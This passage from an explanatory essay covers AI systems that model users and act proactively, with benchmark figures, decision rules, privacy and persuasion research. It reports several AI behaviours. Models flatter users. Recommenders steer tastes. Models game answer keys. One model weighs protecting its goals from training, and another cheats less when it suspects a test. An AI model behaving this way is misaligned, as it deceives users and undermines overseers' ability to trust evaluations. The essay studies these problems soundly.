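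Fei and Zhao tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 448 scenes in text, pictures or video. They scored the models by F1, which has a maximum of 100 and falls with both wrong choices and missed correct ones.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Options without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | 74.6 |
| Majority vote over six reasoned answers | 77.9 |
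| Structured notes on the physical and mental state | 82.6 |
| Full method | 87.9 |
| Full method without the mental state | 75.8 |
| Full method without the physical state | 71.4 |
| Human participants | 98.5 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the full method's gain over direct answers was largest in scenes about relations between people (26.4 points) and smallest in scenes about objects and resources (14.0 points). When the researchers supplied the correct next states, the model's overall score rose from 90.7 to 94.2. This was the largest gain from correcting any single stage, so predicting how a situation would change was a bigger problem than describing it.

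The results show that writing out mental states helps these models predict what a character will do. A model that answers directly may still represent those states, since its weights are the same in both cases and writing the states out may only help it use a representation it already has. The scenes are also invented, each with one correct answer, and people agree on nearly all of them. Leila's reasons for opening a video site are not in the story, and even an observer who knew her well might get them wrong.

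The method also mainly models people in general, because it predicts a character from the scene and has no history of that individual. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) uses the similar name "Mental World Model" for a framework that does include history and simulates how past experience influences a person's mental state over time.

### What someone wants and what is good for them

Even if a system correctly infers that Leila enjoys the videos, she may also wish she watched fewer of them, just as the owner of the pantry wants Doritos but would rather not want them. Kleinberg and colleagues define a person's preferences as what they would choose if they chose more deliberately. This rule is reasonable for snacks, but it is a judgement about which of a person's conflicting wishes should count, and no record of behaviour can justify it. Shaikh and colleagues disagree among themselves about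 which wishes should count. When they discuss an assistant that cancels a student's meetings with an adviser to leave more time for ice cream, the first author jokes that his real self would enjoy procrastinating.

What Leila deliberately chooses may not be good for her, because her choices can rest on mistakes. She might sincerely want to sleep five hours a night so she can train more, and be wrong about how that will affect her running. A system that can forecast her injuries and race times under each plan can give her information she needs. But like the transition model in a planner, it predicts only what would follow from each choice, and someone still has to decide how much a faster race is worth compared with a year of tiredness.

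Asking Leila would settle some of this with less effort than collecting another month of screenshots. But people often struggle to put their motives into words, which is why Zhao and colleagues tried to infer them. An inferred motive is most useful as a question to ask her, such as whether she is having trouble sleeping, because she can then correct a wrong guess.

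## Assistants that act on predicted needs

A proactive assistant is an AI system that offers help or acts before anyone asks. It observes what the user is doing, infers what they might need and estimates whether they would want help with it now. It then asks the user, suggests something, acts or waits. People don't always want help with what they need. For example, someone who needs more sleep may not want a reminder halfway through a video.

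### When acting pays

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out a rule for when an assistant should act on a predicted need, using LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people arrange meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut used its text to estimate the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 example messages. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

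Let p be the probability that the user wants the help, B the benefit of acting if they do, and C the cost of acting if they don't, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose Leila's running club emails to propose moving Saturday's run, and her assistant could accept and rearrange her weekend. If she wants this, it saves her 5 minutes. If she doesn't, she spends 20 minutes apologising and putting everything back. Acting breaks even when the probability that she wants the change is 20/25, so the assistant should act only if it is more than 80 per cent sure. If it acted at 70 per cent, she would lose 2.5 minutes on average.

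The threshold depends on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating, and if that harm rose to 45 minutes, the threshold would be 0.9. Help is worth more to someone in a hurry, and if its value rose to 20 minutes while the harm stayed at 20, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

Horvitz adds the option of asking. Suppose that a question saves Leila a net 4 minutes if she wants the change, after the time she spends reading and answering it, and takes 1 minute of her time if she doesn't.

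| Probability that she wants the change | Average value of acting (minutes) | Average value of asking (minutes) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17.5 | −0.5 | Do nothing |
| 50% | −7.5 | 1.5 | Ask |
| 80% | 0 | 3 | Ask |
| 90% | 2.5 | 3.5 | Ask |
| 98% | 4.5 | 3.9 | Act |

Asking is best between 20 and 95 per cent, so an assistant that can ask needs to be surer before it acts.

LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. When it could not determine which day a message referred to, it opened the most likely week. It also waited before offering help, because Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted it.

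### How often assistants guess right

*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that follows a conversation and decides after each new piece of it whether to help. Its central model, IntentFlow, either stays silent, gives quick help such as explaining a term, or searches its stored memories of the user before deciding whether to speak.

The researchers tested IntentFlow and nine other models on 100 transcribed conversations from work, study and daily life. Human-edited labels marked 41.9 per cent of the 3,936 turns as moments when the user needed help, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the models' replies met those needs. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two using Bayes' rule. They show how often the user would have needed help when a model spoke up, first at the test's 41.9 per cent rate of need and then at a hypothetical rate of 5 per cent.

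| Model | Needs met | False alarms | Justified interruptions, in the test | Justified interruptions, if needs are rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 14.8% | 80% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 21.7% | 73% | 17% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.5% | 12.0% | 80% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 6.6% | 81% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, from which IntentFlow was built | 28.8% | 11.1% | 65% | 12% |

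IntentFlow's training on this task nearly tripled the share of needs it met. But even in the test, it would only just reach the 0.8 threshold from Leila's weekend. If needs were rare, only 23 per cent of its interruptions would be warranted, so it could reasonably ask her a question but should not rearrange anything. These shares are also slightly too high, because they leave out the times when a model responded to a real need with something useless.

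False alarms became more common as conversations went on. Gemini 3 Flash intervened unnecessarily on 3.8 per cent of the relevant turns at the start and 27.1 per cent by turns 57 to 60. For IntentFlow, the rate rose from 13.4 to 18.8 per cent. Xie and colleagues compared small, fast models because late help is often useless, so the results do not show how well the largest models of late 2026 would do.

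Other researchers have built simulated homes in which one AI plays a resident and rates another AI's suggestions. An assistant that learned from these ratings steadily improved across 32 invented personalities. This shows that an assistant can adapt to consistent feedback, which real people may not give.

Products in use already do some of this. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor in Melbourne, describes asking an AI assistant about a child's rash and getting a sensible answer, followed by a question about whether the child was a patient or a grandchild. The assistant had remembered the grandchildren from earlier conversations. One example doesn't show how often such remarks are wrong, and that error rate matters more than the example to anyone deciding whether to let the product act.

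### Noticing what the user has missed

The same rule that discourages rearranging a weekend can favour warning someone of a danger. Suppose Leila's messages mention a pain in her shin that has become sharper over three weeks, and she has not connected the remarks. If a warning about a possible stress fracture would do 100 units of good when correct and 2 units of harm when wrong, an assistant should give it whenever the probability of a fracture is above 2/102, or about 2 per cent, even though the warning will probably be wrong.

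The best argument for proactive assistants is that people can't ask about a problem they haven't noticed. Blashki sees promise in systems that detect burnout or worsening mood from gradual changes in someone's language, although this research is still at an early stage. Xie and colleagues' test included warnings about risks, reminders and gaps in the user's knowledge. IntentFlow met 83.4 per cent of these needs, about the same as for more direct ones such as looking something up. People may also be unable to ask at the right moment, for example during a meeting.

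A low threshold for each warning can still produce too many warnings. If the assistant mentioned every danger with a 2 per cent chance, Leila might soon ignore all its warnings, including the one about her shin. The harm from a false alarm therefore includes how it affects her response to the next warning.

### Wrong guesses

Horvitz's rule works only if the assistant's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the assistant rearranges Leila's plans whenever it calculates a 90 per cent chance of being right, but is right in only 70 per cent of those cases. By its estimate, each change saves her 2.5 minutes on average, but she actually loses 2.5. The false alarms in Xie and colleagues' test are the best evidence that such mistakes would be common. A mistake of this kind could begin with a profile like the one in which a phishing email was treated as a sign of the recipient's interests.

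An assistant can act on less certain predictions when its actions are easy to reverse. If Leila could undo the changes to her weekend in one minute, the threshold for acting would fall from 80 to 17 per cent, so even an assistant that guesses poorly could do more good than harm. But she couldn't undo a message it had already sent to her employer about her health.

### Detailed profiles

An assistant that predicts needs well may hold information that would harm the user if someone else read it. For example, it might write "probable injury, poor sleep" based on Leila's searches for knee braces and her activity at one in the morning. An insurer or a jealous partner could read that note as easily as she can. Since Leila never told the assistant about an injury or poor sleep, she may not know there is anything to protect. The earlier experiments on age, income and motives are good evidence that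 systems can make such inferences, but they do not show how often profiles leak or how companies use them.

Evidence is weaker for the common fear that a detailed profile would make political messages much more persuasive. Argyle (2025) compared several kinds of AI persuasion and found that messages tailored to the recipient did not have much more effect than a single generic one. This finding is less reassuring about other misuses, such as fraud, because a fraudster gains a lot from knowing which bank someone uses and when they are likely to be tired.

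### Flattery

A system that learns from people's approval may learn to predict what will please them instead of what is true. Suppose Leila asks whether five hours of sleep is enough while she trains, hoping the answer is yes. If users approve of an honest answer 60 per cent of the time and a reassuring one 80 per cent of the time, training on their approval favours reassurance. The system might represent the facts about sleep correctly and still not use them in its answer. A good user model makes the problem worse, because the system can use it to predict what each person hopes to hear.

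In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update made the model flatter users excessively. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

A system can adapt to a user without flattering them. For example, it can give a nervous beginner and an experienced coach the same facts in different words. To distinguish adaptation from flattery, a tester could ask the same factual question while posing as two users with opposite opinions, then check whether the substance of the answer changes.

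### Steering people towards easier wishes

A system rewarded for satisfying someone over a long period can gain by changing what they want, even if nobody asked it to. Suppose a recommender can please Leila on 60 per cent of evenings by offering her varied films. Ten evenings of crime dramas would please her only 40 per cent of the time, but would narrow her tastes so that the system could then please her on 80 per cent of evenings. Over 100 evenings, variety produces 60 successes, while starting with crime dramas produces 76 (4 in the first ten evenings and 72 in the rest). A system that considers only the current evening would choose variety, but one that maximises the total would choose the crime dramas.

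Xie and colleagues write the aim of a proactive assistant as a long-term total:

Σ γᵗ (help at time t − λ × intrusion at time t)

Here λ sets how heavily intrusion counts, and γ gives less weight to later moments. The formula does not distinguish between meeting a need and creating one that is easy to meet. IntentFlow learned from prepared conversations, so its replies could not change what anyone later wanted. The risk of creating needs applies to systems that learn from their effects on real users over months.

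Experiments on persuasion give some evidence about whether an assistant could shift someone's wishes that far. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems moved people about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

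The AI systems apparently won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI limited to human length and speed no longer had a lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. Like Argyle's result, this does not suggest that persuasive power comes mainly from a detailed model of the listener.

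People's beliefs about AI may also make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which makes arguing with it seem pointless.

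In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to an everyday assistant that steers its user. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

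Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that strong results in studies have not turned into persuasion in the real world. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also argues that influence is harder to achieve in the real world, and it separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The open conversation was the more effective method and, by that distinction, also the more defensible one.

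The eight-week result is the most relevant evidence here. It is reassuring about covert political influence, but less so about proactive assistants in general. These assistants can start conversations, which weakens the point that users have to seek out persuasion, although people can still ignore them. The experiment also concerned only one policy. People may hold their tastes in films or their daily routines less firmly than their politics, and an assistant can shape those tastes and routines by choosing what to offer, without arguing.

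### Predictions that make themselves come true

An assistant can also change someone's behaviour by acting on a forecast of it. Suppose Leila has a 70 per cent chance of keeping up her running if the assistant sends reminders and a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't. The assistant predicts that she will give up and stops the reminders to avoid nagging her. Stopping them raises the chance that its prediction comes true from 30 to 60 per cent.

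The assistant's records will make its forecast that Leila would quit look accurate, because they contain no evidence of what she would have done if the reminders had continued. A model of Leila and the assistant together can predict those records perfectly and still be wrong about that. To find out, a company could continue the reminders for a random half of the users whom the assistant expects to quit, then compare how many quit in each half.

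A prediction can also affect people by changing how they see themselves. Blashki cites research showing that people readily absorb others' classifications of them, particularly those that seem authoritative. ChatGPT once summarised Blashki's year from 909 conversations and produced a portrait of objects, including a stethoscope and a mug of peppermint tea. Blashki accepted it without question and was uneasy about having done so. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how people describe themselves, not how they later behave. Still, someone who reads that they are "regularly distracted" may stop trying to concentrate.

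A useful warning can prevent the event it predicts. If the assistant predicts a stress fracture and Leila rests, the fracture may never happen, and the prediction will look like a false alarm. Scoring an assistant only on whether its forecasts came true would therefore penalise the useful warning and reward the forecast that led her to quit.

### Predicting the grader

During training, people or programs grade a model's answers, and the model can score well by predicting what these graders will reward, just as it can by predicting what Leila wants. If a test's answer key contains a mistake, for example, the highest-scoring answer is the mistaken one. OpenAI has observed models reasoning at length about what a test rewards, and sometimes getting it wrong. A model may recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience.

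Some models also consider how a grade will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later. Højmark and Newman, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, had not tried to elicit this, and the tests did not mention training. They think such reasoning could lead a model with bad goals to behave well in training so that it keeps those goals. They did not conclude that GLM-5.3 was doing this, since it seemed to believe that its developers intended the goals it was protecting. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning.

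Anthropic reported a related episode from the training of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026), the model knew that a published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward that answer. It considered the idea that giving the expected answer might stop training from weakening its honesty, appeared to dismiss the idea, and gave the expected answer anyway. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic did not judge the episode to be misaligned and found no wider pattern of self-preservation, but it built a test of whether models protect their goals from training.

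Both reports show why good behaviour in a test has become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though neither shows that a model has lasting goals of its own. In a small, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. The model cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version's behaviour. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

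In 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audit, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal state linked an awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A proactive assistant with the same awareness might ask permission less reliably in someone's home than in tests.

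### Safeguards

Letting people read and correct an assistant's model of them works best when the model consists of written notes, since people normally can't see the estimates in a network's activations. Even when people can read the notes, they may not check them carefully, as Blashki's reaction to the portrait suggests.

Horvitz's rule implies that an assistant should ask before taking consequential actions. If a mistaken payment would cost Leila 2,000 and a correct one would save her 5, the assistant would need to be more than 99.7 per cent sure before acting alone, and few systems can justify such confidence. Asking protects her only if she considers the question, and people who get dozens of requests a day may approve them without reading. An assistant should therefore save its questions for actions that risk large losses or are hard to reverse. The wording of the question also matters,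 because a persuasive assistant could get approval for almost anything reasonable, and Tomaino's results suggest that people may not argue.

Limits on storage reduce the harm from a leak or a change in a company's policy, and they work even when the user isn't paying attention. They also make the assistant less useful, since one that deletes everything after a week could not notice that Leila's shin has been getting worse for three weeks. A reasonable compromise is to delete raw material such as screenshots quickly and keep a few short notes with expiry dates. Storage limits would do little about persuasion, which seems to depend more on supplying general information than on personal details.

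Having people judge an assistant's answers later addresses flattery more directly. Tonight, Leila might prefer the reassuring answer about sleep, but after two months of training she might rate the honest one higher. Rewarding the later rating would favour honesty in this case. Delayed ratings are slower and more expensive to collect, and harder to interpret, because many other things affect how two months of training turn out. A model can also learn to predict what people will prefer after reflection, but this helps only to the extent that reflection brings their judgement closer to the truth.

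Reflection works less well against steering, because steering can change the tastes by which a user judges the system. If ten evenings of crime dramas change Leila's tastes and the next ninety evenings suit her new ones, she might sincerely say that the recommender served her well. A company could also ask her at the start what she hopes to get from the recommender, and judge the results against both answers. The recommender can't have influenced her first answer, although she may later change her mind for good reasons of her own.
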